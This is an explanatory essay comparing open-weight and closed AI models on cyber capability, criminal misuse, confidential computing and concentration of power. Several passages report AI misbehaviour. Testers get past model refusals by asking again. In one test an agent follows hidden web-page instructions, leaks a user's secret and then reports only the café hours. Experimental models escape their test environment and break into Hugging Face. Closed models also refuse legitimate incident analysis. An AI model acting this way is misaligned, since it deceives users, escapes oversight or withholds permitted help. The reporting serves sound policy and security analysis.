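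Judging each release separately also hides a gradual rise in risk. If ten developers in a row each publish a model that raises the criminals' success rate by 2 percentage points, the rate climbs from 20 to 40 percent. Each developer can truthfully report that its release added only 20 break-ins a year, even though the ten releases together added 200. Tse and colleagues recognize this and ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

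On Moonshot's own test, where a lower score is safer, the released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 4.7 points below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. Without the removal of hacking material, it would have scored 4.8 points above it. The result was close to Moonshot's stated aim of not pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. A reduction that looks small relative to a model's total ability can therefore still matter if it keeps the release from setting a new record.

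### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

The delay before an open-weight model matches the best closed ones gives defenders time to prepare. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, is the UK AI Security Institute's first estimate of that delay in hacking ability. It puts the delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

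The institute used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what an unfamiliar program does. The tasks ranged from ones a technically minded beginner could manage to ones that would require an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February.

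The other kind of test was a simulated break-in. In the institute's main example, The Last Ones, a model that already has a foothold in a company's network has to complete 32 steps across about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, which puts it almost seven months behind. The institute considers this weaker evidence than the results on separate tasks because it has far fewer simulated networks. A model with enough hacking knowledge may also stall because it is bad at long projects.

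| Open-weight model | Test | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Separate tasks | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Separate tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated break-in | Almost 7 months |

Safeguards did little to stop the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again. The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full run at the simulated break-in cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

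GLM-5.2 soon lost its lead. Later in July, the institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before its weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated break-in on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

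A 10 percent success rate is worrying because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. This would be harder against a real company, because the simulated network had no alarms or staff watching it, and repeated failures might alert a real security team. Kimi K3 also did much worse than the best closed models on a test of 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. It never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

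In April 2026, two of those closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the British institute had ever measured. The institute warned that its estimate of four to seven months didn't predict how soon open-weight models would make the same jump. In September, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models are six to seven months behind in hacking is also based on GLM-5.3 (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

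Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* uses the delay to argue against restricting open weights. It points out that people also predicted disaster from open-weight models after GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and that both alarms passed. It calls the delay a blessing and estimates it at 6 to 18 months. The British measurements suggest that defenders have less time than that, at least for hacking. The earlier alarms are also limited evidence, because neither GPT-2 nor GPT-4 could carry out a 32-step attack by itself.

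### Cyberattacks

Tests show what a model could do for an attacker, but not how often attackers use it. Most documented cases of AI in cyberattacks involve closed models. Anthropic could describe 832 banned accounts in detail because it had the users' conversations.

Fewer public cases involve open-weight models, and investigators usually find them by studying malicious software after an attack. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described a program called LameHug that arrived in emails to government officials. The program used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to write commands for collecting files from the victim's computer. Investigators could identify the model because the program contained its requests to the model. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state hacking group.

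LameHug used an open-weight model through an online hosting service, which could have seen and blocked its requests. If the attackers had instead run the model on their own machine to write the commands in advance, the victim's computer would have held only the finished commands, with nothing to show which model had written them.

A month later, the security company ESET reported finding ransomware that used a downloadable version of gpt-oss. The program turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University, so it showed that such an attack was possible but was not a real attack.

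Risky Biz's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that open-weight models are now extremely useful for several parts of an attack, and that nobody can keep these abilities from malicious users any longer. Its evidence includes an independent evaluation in which a Kimi model competed well with the leading closed models of its time. This gives companies good reason to prepare, but it doesn't document actual attacks.

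### Sexual abuse images

Open models play a much larger part in the production of child sexual abuse images. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic abuse material. They cite the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such images online and works to remove them, and other researchers. IWF analysts can learn which tools offenders use because offenders discuss them on forums.

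In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation found more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted to a single dark-web forum in one month. Its analysts examined about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be illegal under British law. The count covers only images posted to that forum, so it excludes any that offenders made and kept private.

Open models lag behind closed ones, but that delay offers no protection here, because image models are small enough to run on a home computer and the ones people downloaded years ago are already good enough for this purpose. A new text model adds little or nothing to the harm. The first capable image models with downloadable weights may have added a great deal, because offenders previously needed much more skill to make a realistic picture.

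Closed models can produce such images too if their provider's safeguards are poor. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, xAI's closed model, to make sexualized pictures of real women and some children. The public found out quickly because Grok posted many of the pictures on the social network X. The company could then restrict the feature for everyone.

### Fraud

Providers also supply much of the public evidence on fraud. OpenAI, for example, has described ChatGPT users who ran dating scams and posed as law firms. Scammers mostly need fluent, believable messages, which a small local model can write, so a ban from ChatGPT may not hinder them much.

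Some criminals sell chatbots for writing fraudulent emails and malicious software. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, examined two of these in 2025 and got them to reveal their hidden instructions. One ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and the other on Grok. Customers of both services used somebody else's server, so even those using the Mixtral chatbot weren't running a model locally.

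Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects a larger criminal market of this kind, in which some people run powerful open-weight models and sell access to others. Hardly any attackers own a machine that can run GLM-5.2, and this market would let them use it without one. Buying access would also put them at risk, because police who seized the seller's server might find their requests.

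In many fraud cases, only the criminals know which software they used. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated imitations of senior colleagues. Public accounts don't identify the tools. The employee saw only the imitations, which look much the same whether they are made with a cloud service or on the criminals' own computer.

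### Why local misuse rarely enters the record

Providers can search their own logs for misuse and publish what they find, but nobody can search the logs of everyone who runs a model at home. Suppose 1,000 criminals use AI, half through closed services and half on their own machines. If providers catch 20 percent of the first group and investigators identify 1 percent of the second, the public record will contain 100 cases involving closed models and 5 involving local ones. Closed-model users will then make up about 95 percent of the recorded cases, although they are only half of the criminals using AI.

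The invented detection rates could be too high or too low, but the real ones are surely unequal. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that local misuse is rare. It is also weak evidence of a large hidden problem, because attackers may prefer closed models, which are easier to use, generally more capable and often cheaper than buying a suitable computer. Attackers may accept the risk of a ban for these advantages, just as most lawful users accept a loss of privacy.

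Commercial interests also affect the evidence. When Anthropic reports misuse of Claude, it shows that its monitoring works, and when it reports that GLM-5.3 is dangerous, it is describing a competitor's model. Companies that publish weights benefit from finding that their releases add little risk.

Better evidence could come from people who see the results of crime regardless of which model the criminal used. Police could record which AI models they find on seized computers, and insurers and security firms could do the same when they investigate computer break-ins. These records would still miss offenders who are never caught, but they wouldn't overrepresent misuse of closed models as heavily as providers' reports do.

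### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Supporters of open weights argue that defenders can use the same models as attackers, so publishing a model may leave the public no worse off. Moonshot gives the example of teams looking for flaws in old software that rarely gets a security review. The argument is strongest in computer security, where finding a flaw helps both sides and a defender who finds it first can fix it.

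Defenders have already used AI models to find many software flaws. Anthropic gave trusted organizations early access to Mythos Preview, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. The team that won a contest run by DARPA, a US defense research agency, fine-tuned a model to find and repair flaws, according to Thinking Machines. Having a model's weights lets a team fine-tune it more freely, and lets a bank examine its own programs without sending them to an outside company.

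Finding a software flaw protects users only once they install the fix. Suppose a model helps a developer write a fix in one day, and a hospital takes 60 days to test and install it. An attacker who studies the published fix with a similar model may need only a day to work out how to exploit the flaw. The hospital would then be exposed for 59 days. Better models speed up both the developer and the attacker, but they do little to shorten the time the hospital needs to test and install the fix.

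In biology, defense is much slower than in software. A model might help someone design a pathogen and help someone else design a vaccine, but the vaccine still has to go through trials, manufacture and delivery to millions of people. Tse and colleagues mention a more practical defense, in which companies that make DNA to order check each request for dangerous sequences. This screening can work without publishing the weights of a model that can provide detailed information about pathogens.

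The balance is worse still for sexual abuse images. Platforms use AI to detect them, but access to the same image generator does nothing for a child shown in one. Fraud falls in between. Small websites can use open-weight classifiers to catch scam messages, and OpenAI has published some models for this kind of filtering. But the targets are often individuals who have no detection software and little reason to suspect a video call showing a familiar face.

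Providers can also give defenders strong models without releasing them to everyone, because many defenders can prove who they are. A provider can approve a hospital's security team and monitor how it uses the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Z.ai followed part of this approach with GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues report that the company first had vetted security partners test the model, then gave more users access through its servers, and finally published the weights. This gave a head start only to the defenders Z.ai had approved.

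Saxe objects that access to Mythos was so narrow that many defenders couldn't use the best closed model, while attackers could download models that were nearly as good. Small companies, volunteer programmers and security teams in countries that American providers don't serve are the least likely to get approval. An open-weight model may be the only strong tool they can get, and withholding it would make their systems easier to attack with the models that criminals already have.

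## Arrangements between the public cloud and the user's own machine

A clinic may want to use a stronger model than its own computers can run, but not want a cloud company to read its patients' records. Special hardware can prevent the company from reading them, and a contract can forbid it to store anything. The clinic can also rent a machine, or do the most sensitive work on its own computers. These options differ in how much privacy they give, and most make misuse harder to detect.

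### How sealed hardware works

Confidential computing decrypts a prompt inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of the server's hardware that the server's operator shouldn't be able to read. Suppose the woman with low ferritin sends her question to such a service.

Remote attestation lets a user's phone check a cloud server's software before sending it the user's data. When the server starts, its processor computes a digital fingerprint of the software it loads. The phone contacts the server and receives a statement containing the fingerprint and a public encryption key, signed using a secret key built into the processor at the factory. The phone checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that the fingerprint matches software the provider has approved. If either check fails, the phone doesn't send the data.

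If both checks succeed, the phone encrypts her question so that only the sealed part of the server can decrypt it. The machines that route the question handle only encrypted data. Inside the sealed part, the software decrypts the question, the model writes an answer, and the software encrypts the answer for her phone and deletes the question. The processor also encrypts anything it writes to the server's memory chips.

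Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* that working on encrypted data without decrypting it is practical only for simple tasks, and that running a modern model this way takes millions to billions of times more computation. Sealed hardware slows processing much less. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that it reduced the amount of text a server could process by 4 to 7 percent.

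### What outsiders can check

Apple has used this method since 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* promises that nobody but the user can access the data, "not even Apple" staff with administrative access, and that servers keep nothing after they answer. Apple lists the fingerprints of its server software in a public log that it can't secretly edit, and an iPhone will send data only to a server whose software is in the log. Apple also publishes the software so researchers can look for hidden ways to copy data. It allows itself up to 90 days to publish, so a phone may send data to a server running software that no outsider has examined yet.

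Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a system that makes nearly the same promise, but outsiders could check less of it at launch. Google published fingerprints of the software, which can show that a program has changed but not what it does, and planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence later. A user's device relied on a key that Google's internal systems released only to servers they had approved, so Google decided which servers were genuine.

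Google hired Anderson and colleagues, from the security company NCC Group, to review the system. They concluded that it protects users well against a rogue employee, but that Google as an organization could still extract users' data. They considered this unavoidable because whoever designs the hardware can build in a way to copy the data passing through it. Google's promise that even Google can't see the data is therefore too strong. The review excluded the AMD-based platform on which several of the sealed servers run.

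Smaller companies can be more open. Goodin (2026), in *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did*, describes Confer, an open-source chatbot meant to keep chats unreadable to its operator, hackers and the police. But a service can pass attestation and still have a back door. *Is private inference real yet?*, an independent scorecard, found that in May 2026 one group of models on a service called RedPill was running software with a remote login for the operator. The hardware reported the software's fingerprint correctly, but the login was part of that software. Another service, Near AI, got a better grade because it publicly records every fingerprint change, and a compatible program on the user's side stops connecting until someone has reviewed the change.

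Very few users could do such a review themselves, so the woman with the blood test would have to trust that somebody competent had read the code and would speak out if it copied her question.

### What the user still has to trust

Attestation relies on the company that put the secret keys into the chips. Anyone who controls those keys could certify a server that isn't sealed. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) pointed out that Apple effectively owns the keys for its system, which limits what attestation can prove about Apple. In 2026 Apple began running some requests on Google's servers, with processors from Intel and Nvidia. For parts that could leak data, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* requires attestation based on at least two independent manufacturers, so one dishonest or hacked company couldn't falsely certify a server by itself.

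The fingerprint also has to cover everything that affects privacy. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, warns that a setting left out of it could change what the software does without changing the fingerprint. Security reviewers emphasized this weakness when they examined Meta's system for AI in WhatsApp. They found 28 problems, eight of them serious, and Meta fixed the serious ones before launch.

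These protections also depend on the server's physical security. In late 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue published *TEE.fail*, an attack in which they connected an inexpensive device to a server's memory and recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek reports that the attack could also defeat Nvidia's protection for AI chips. Someone with stolen keys could make an ordinary server pass the phone's checks. Intel and AMD don't plan to fix the problem, according to SC Media.

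Attaching a device to a server requires physical access, which a remote hacker lacks but the company that owns the data center has. The sealed hardware is meant mainly to keep that company out. Apple tries to make such attacks less useful by photographing components in detail before sealing each server, and by preventing anyone from steering a particular person's requests to a particular machine. For example, if an attacker had tampered with 10 of 10,000 servers, and each request could be decrypted by 20 servers chosen without knowing who sent it, the attacker could read at most about 2 percent of requests (20 × 10/10,000) and couldn't choose whose.

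Sealed hardware still protects users' data much better than a provider's promise not to look at it. An employee can break that promise with a few keystrokes, while getting data out of a well-built sealed system takes hardware tampering, a hidden flaw or the cooperation of several departments. But users can't be as certain of their privacy as they would be running a model on a laptop with the wifi off.

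### What happens to misuse detection

If the provider can't read prompts, its staff can't review suspicious conversations or send them to the police. Meta accepted this limit when it announced Incognito Chat, a private mode for its chatbot in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app, in May 2026. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) describes the safeguards that remain. The model can refuse a request or point someone in distress to expert help. Classifiers inside the sealed hardware can block an answer, and the system can temporarily block a user who keeps trying to get around its safeguards. Nobody at Meta sees the request or the refusal unless the user reports the chat.

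Incognito Chat also deletes the conversation when the user leaves, so no software can look for patterns across several days. It handles only text, which avoids abusive images but means the woman with the blood test couldn't upload a photo of her lab report.

In a case like Tumbler Ridge, the model might have refused to discuss an attack, but no employee would have read the conversations or had the chance to call the police. The company would also be harder to sue. Christakis and Swire note that lawsuits against chatbot companies often depend on what the company knew, and a company that can't read chats knows much less. Privacy protects the user, but it also gives the provider a way to avoid responsibility. Christakis and Swire suggest holding companies accountable for how they design safeguards instead of how they handle individual conversations.

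### Letting out a warning without the conversation

A sealed system could also send the provider a limited warning. For example, Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's system for zero-retention customers, sends OpenAI the type and severity of a problem. If there were ten types and four levels of severity, there would be 40 possible warnings, so each would carry less information than an ordinary typed character (under six bits).

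A short warning can still be wrong. In the earlier example of a million conversations, human reviewers cleared nearly all of the classifier's false alarms. In a sealed system, a second model would have to replace the reviewers, and it might make the same mistakes as the classifier. OpenAI lets a business investigate a warning in its own records and share the relevant conversation if it wants to appeal. A bank can do that fairly easily, but a therapist would have to reveal a patient's secrets to prove that a conversation was innocent. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds such systems, lists appeals among their remaining challenges.

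Short warnings can also reveal a lot if the provider chooses the categories badly. A government could pressure a provider into adding "protest planning" to the list, and a single warning would then be enough to identify a dissident.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make such releases visible. Before any information from a conversation can leave the sealed hardware, the system must record exactly what it is releasing, to whom and why. The user can read this record, and the provider can't secretly change it.

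One test of the idea used an AI agent that knew a user's secret and had been told not to share it. The user asked for a café's opening hours, and the café's web page contained hidden instructions to send the secret elsewhere. The agent sent the secret and told the user only the opening hours. The system didn't stop the leak, but the record showed the user that it had happened. In a separate test on everyday agent tasks, keeping these records made the tasks take about 0.5 percent longer.

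This works well when the provider might abuse its access but badly when the user is dangerous, because someone planning a murder could read in the record that the system had just reported the plan. An attacker could also use the record to learn which requests set off a warning. Delaying the user's access to certain records, perhaps with a judge's approval, would help with both problems but weaken the guarantee that makes the system trustworthy.

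### Who would set and audit the checks

The provider currently decides what counts as misuse and how suspicious a conversation must be before the system acts. Publishing the full classifier would let users see what it flags, but attackers could test messages on a copy until they found wording it missed.

Outside auditors could examine the checks without making them public. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a trial in which an outside organization, AVERI, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside sealed hardware. AVERI's encrypted questions, which no model had processed before, covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and its staff judged the answers. The method protects the test questions and the company's model. The trial tested a model's answers, but auditors could use the same method to measure how often a misuse classifier misses real threats or flags harmless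 conversations.

An auditor would also need to know that the company was using the classifier it had submitted. Gloria Z suggests that auditors could check each server's attestation, as a user's phone does, and confirm that requests pass through the approved safeguards. But a company could run another, undisclosed sealed server without those safeguards, so the auditor would also have to account for all the company's machines.

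It would make sense for lawmakers, who can be voted out, to decide which kinds of warning may leave the sealed hardware, and for independent auditors to publish the classifier's error rates. The provider would still build the classifier. Without some division of responsibility like this, users would have to trust the provider's judgment with even less evidence about it than they have now.

*When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) describes another approach, in which an outside company checks an AI agent's actions while the data stays encrypted. The company returns an encrypted result that it can't read. The result could warn users that their agent was about to do something harmful, but it wouldn't alert anyone else to a harmful user.

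### Contracts that forbid retention

A no-retention contract is simpler than sealed hardware, and it leaves no old prompts for a thief or a court to take. But a customer can't easily verify that the provider keeps nothing, and the contract doesn't prevent someone from intercepting requests as they arrive.

OpenAI's terms for zero retention also leave it considerable control. OpenAI has to approve each customer, and customers become responsible for making sure their own users follow its rules. Features that store files or process large batches of requests aren't eligible. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a customer after giving written notice. It then keeps the customer's data in encrypted logs that people don't normally read, unless a severe risk requires staff to review flagged requests.

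### Other people's machines and open weights

A customer who uses an open-weight model through a third-party host can switch to another host, though the new one may run a more compressed version that gives worse answers. Any host can read the prompts and check them for misuse, but an attacker banned by one host can move to another as easily as an honest customer.

Renting a whole machine gives the customer control over the software and model version. A customer with sensitive data might rent one with sealed hardware, which keeps out the machine's owner. Biderman, Narayan and Ré built a chat system this way in *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) and found that the sealing added negligible delay with larger models, such as one with 32 billion parameters. This gives the customer privacy close to that of a local model without buying the hardware. But the machine's owner can't easily see whether the customer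 is summarizing medical notes or writing ransomware.

Closed models can also run in sealed hardware outside their developer's data centers. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a system in which the developer sends the key to its encrypted weights only after checking the machine. The customer can use the model but not copy it, and the developer doesn't need to see the prompts. The developer could presumably still recall the model by refusing to send the key the next time the machine starts.

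### Using local and cloud models together

Many people can use different arrangements for different tasks. A lawyer could use a local model for a client's confession and a cloud model for a question about published case law. But remembering to switch is difficult, especially when the cloud model is better and a deadline is near.

Software can also remove personal details before text leaves the user's machine. AiNews reports that OpenAI has released Privacy Filter, a model that does this and is small enough to run locally. According to TokenFeed's *OpenAI builds a tool to hide your data from tools like OpenAI*, the model misses some unusual names, works less reliably outside English, and needs human checking in healthcare.

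Small error rates add up. If a patient's note contains 20 identifying details and a filter catches each one 98 percent of the time, the chance that it catches all of them is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent. About one note in three would go to the cloud with an identifying detail still in it. Even a perfectly masked note might describe a disease rare enough to identify the patient.

The table compares these arrangements.

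| Arrangement | Privacy | Continuity | Misuse detection | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model in sealed hardware | Strong, if the hardware and software are sound | The provider can end access | Automatic checks, with a warning to the provider in some designs | Possible |
| Closed model with a no-retention contract | The provider handles readable text but promises not to keep it | The provider can end access or change the terms | Automatic checks, with human review in some cases | Possible |
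| Open-weight model at a third-party host | The host can read prompts | The customer can change hosts | The host can monitor its own customers | Impossible |
| Open-weight model on a rented machine | Good, and better with sealed hardware | The customer can move the weights | Little or none | Impossible |
| Local model for sensitive work, cloud model for the rest | Strong for whatever stays local | Local work can continue without the cloud | Only in the cloud | Possible only for a closed cloud model |

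### How a clinic might choose

Suppose a small clinic in the United States wants a model to summarize notes on 150 patients a day to help doctors prepare for appointments. Each summary is about 300 tokens long. The workstation from the earlier cost example writes 300 tokens a second, so it would need two and a half minutes a day to write them all, plus the time to read the notes. The clinic can therefore do this locally if a local model is good enough.

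To find out, the clinic could run 200 old notes through a local model and a cloud model and have doctors look for serious omissions, such as a missing allergy. It would need a suitable contract before sending notes to the cloud service. If the local model made four such mistakes and the cloud model made one, the difference could easily be chance. If doctors instead checked 2,000 notes and found 40 mistakes from the local model and 10 from the cloud model, the local model would almost certainly be worse. At those rates, the local model would make three serious mistakes a day and the cloud model fewer than one. A missed allergy can kill someone, so the clinic shouldn't accept that many extra mistakes for the sake of privacy.

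If the local model did about as well and someone at the clinic could keep the workstation secure, the local model would be the better choice for routine summaries. The clinic could use the cloud only for unusually difficult cases, such as a patient with decades of records from several hospitals. If nobody could keep the workstation secure, a cloud service would probably be safer for everything.

To use the cloud, the clinic would need a contract that covers health data. OpenAI offers one, but it doesn't cover live web searches, so a doctor who asked the model to look up a new drug might send patient information outside the agreement. A reviewer could also see a pediatrician's photo of a rash under OpenAI's exception for images that its software flags as possible child abuse. A sealed service would be better for privacy if it offered a suitable health contract and the clinic's own software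 checked the attestation.

The clinic loses little by giving up outside monitoring, because it knows who its staff are and can keep its own log of who summarized which records. Losing automatic corrections is more serious, because a flawed model would keep producing wrong summaries until someone at the clinic heard about the flaw and replaced the file.

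## Who gains power under each arrangement

A clinic can choose between a cloud contract and its own workstation only while several companies want its business and somebody keeps publishing good weights. Millions of such choices also affect how much power AI companies and governments have over everyone else. Some people fear that cloud access will give a few companies and governments too much control over the public, while others worry that published weights will give too much power to anyone who wants to cause a disaster.

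### Does cloud access concentrate power?

Critics of cloud AI argue that people are coming to depend on AI for their work and private decisions. Only a few companies sell the best models. Those companies, and the governments that can give them orders, gain power over users because they can watch what users do and cut off their access.

Some users depend on a provider much more than others. The woman with low ferritin could put her question to a competing chatbot in a minute, whereas Legion LegalTech told a court that losing Fable 5 threatened its existence. The cost of leaving roughly measures this dependence. Suppose a company pays a provider $200,000 a year, and moving to an equally good competitor would cost $60,000 in retesting and staff time. The provider could raise that year's bill by almost $60,000 and staying would still be cheaper than leaving. It could also refuse some requests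 or weaken its privacy terms, as long as the change hurt the company less than moving would.

A provider has some power even over people who could easily leave, because they may not notice that an answer is incomplete and so have no reason to look for a better one elsewhere. OpenAI's decision in October to give less detail about past mass attacks changed what hundreds of millions of people could learn from ChatGPT.

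The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) states that three providers handle roughly 88 percent of US companies' use of language models, which is the usual evidence that few companies sell the best AI. Its author, Hrant Kostanyan, works on AI governance at Reflection, which develops open-weight models and would benefit if customers worried about depending on closed ones. The figure comes from a 2025 report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic and would benefit if investors thought the leading companies were hard to displace.

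Menlo's estimate is at least a year old and covers only U.S. companies that connect their own products to a model, not people who chat with one. In OpenRouter's August 2026 traffic, Chinese open-weight models handled several times as many tokens as American models, which suggests that some customers buy very differently from the companies Menlo covered.

If the estimate is right, this part of the business is highly concentrated. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's market share in percent and adding the squares. Three companies that split 88 percent equally would score 3 × 29.3², or about 2,580, and an unequal split would score higher. The US government's 2023 merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. The time-sharing market in 1981, when no company had more than 7 percent, can't have scored above 700.

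Anthropic's account bans, police demands for ChatGPT conversations and the June suspension leave little doubt that providers and governments can watch and exclude users.

Still, three competing companies have less power than one would, as Anthropic found when OpenAI undercut its 30-day retention rule. That competition helped businesses much more than ordinary consumers, and it can't protect anyone from a government order that applies to every provider.

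### What published weights leave in other hands

Publishing weights spreads control over how existing models are used, but other people still control who can train new models, who can buy the chips and which websites distribute the weights.

Chinese companies had published most of the leading open-weight models by mid-2026, according to the World Economic Forum. A hospital that leaves OpenAI for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro still depends on Moonshot to publish the next version, and the Chinese government could tell Moonshot not to. China's political rules may also affect what a model learns. CrowdStrike gave this explanation for the insecure code that DeepSeek-R1 wrote when prompts mentioned Tibet.

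American companies offer some alternatives, including Amazon's Ergo and Reflection's Beam, which came out in October with 501 billion parameters. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection and was discussing a larger role. Users who choose Beam to avoid depending on a Chinese developer are therefore using a model from a company partly owned by Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI chips.

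Control over chips gives the US government a lot of influence over Chinese open-weight models. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 restricts sales of American AI chips to certain data centers abroad and requires licenses for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Chinese companies had been renting computers abroad with Nvidia chips they couldn't import, and the rule is meant to stop them from doing this on a large scale.

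The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people who expect long delays. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but thinks the gap could grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Zhipu AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but may now have to wait until early 2027 or later.

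A delay like Moonshot's would hurt users who rely on its weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best closed models when Moonshot published it. If Moonshot released a major model every six months, each 64 days behind at launch, its newest model would be about five months behind on average. With a year between releases, it would be about eight months behind. Another developer could fill the gap, and Zhipu has already tried a cheaper approach. In late November it released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

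Closed developers also have some control over how good open-weight models become. Chinese companies have used distillation, which means training on another model's answers, to build strong models with fewer chips. In October Anthropic described new defenses against it. According to Zhou, the company now stops customers from editing earlier parts of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning, looks for accounts that collect answers in bulk, and charges for some suspicious requests even when they return nothing useful. Anthropic estimated that this cut the amount of reasoning people could extract by 90 to 99 percent.

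One source in The Business Times blamed such defenses for part of GLM-5.5's delay. If that's right, at least one leading open-weight developer still depends on access to the closed models its customers are trying to avoid. Anthropic puts the detector's false-positive rate below 0.1 percent, but a company with a million honest business accounts could still flag up to 1,000 of them.

Most people get open weights from Hugging Face. The company raised $235 million in 2023 from investors including Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Intel and IBM, several of which sell cloud computing, chips or closed models. A small stake doesn't let Google decide which files the site carries, but the US government could press Hugging Face, an American company, to remove a model. An intruder who replaced a popular file there would reach everyone who downloaded it afterward.

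These powers are weaker than a cloud provider's, because people would keep the copies they had and could download others from similar sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope in China. Joe Khawam concludes in his Lawfare analysis, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), that export controls can still work on open weights, but only if applied at the right points in the supply chain.

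### Models that only the laboratories use

Developers can withhold their most powerful models from both cloud subscribers and people who run models locally. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected organizations, and OpenAI has tested hacking models that it didn't offer to anyone.

The public learned about some of OpenAI's unreleased models through an accident. In July 2026, according to the World Economic Forum, experimental OpenAI models escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff asked leading closed models to help analyze records of the attack, but the models refused because the work looked like hacking, so the staff used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 instead.

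Kostanyan takes this as evidence that open weights let defenders respond when closed models won't help them. The incident shows how a provider's safeguards can hurt someone with an urgent and legitimate need. But a provider could solve much of the problem by verifying security teams in advance, as Anthropic has begun to do. The incident is weaker evidence about human attackers, because the intruder was a closed-model laboratory's own software. That also shows that keeping weights secret doesn't always prevent a model from doing harm.

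A laboratory can use its best model to build a better one, which gives it an advantage over everyone who has to wait for the model's release. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic produces 80 percent of its code with Claude Code and that OpenAI used one of its models to cut the cost of running its services by 20 percent. Suppose open weights are four months behind the best closed models on sale, and a laboratory uses each new model internally for three months before selling it. The laboratory's staff would then be three months ahead of paying customers and seven months ahead of anyone relying on open weights.

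Releasing every model immediately would reduce this advantage, but it would also give dangerous abilities to people nobody had vetted. By restricting Mythos 5, Anthropic both protects the public from some attackers and increases its own power relative to everyone else.

### When small groups gain power too

Giving more people access to AI makes it harder for one company to control everyone, but it also increases the number of people who could misuse it. Two simplified calculations with invented numbers show why these dangers need different remedies.

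A user who needs only one willing provider benefits from each new one. Suppose each provider has a 50 percent chance of refusing to discuss some lawful but awkward subject, and they decide independently. The chance that all of them refuse is 12.5 percent with three providers and about 0.1 percent with ten.

Now suppose a model could help one person start an epidemic, and each person with access has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. If 100 vetted scientists have access, the chance of a disaster is about 0.01 percent. If a million people have it, the chance is

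1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63,

or 63 percent. Here one bad user is enough, so each additional user adds to the risk.

The calculation oversimplifies the danger. An attacker may need a laboratory, money and practice as well as a model's advice, and somebody else may be able to stop the attempt. Providers may also make similar decisions because they fear the same lawsuit or government, in which case ten of them protect users little better than three. But the comparison explains why a person can reasonably support open weights for most purposes and oppose them for a model that makes it easy to kill many people. The disagreement is then about which abilities are that dangerous and how soon a model will have them.

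### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

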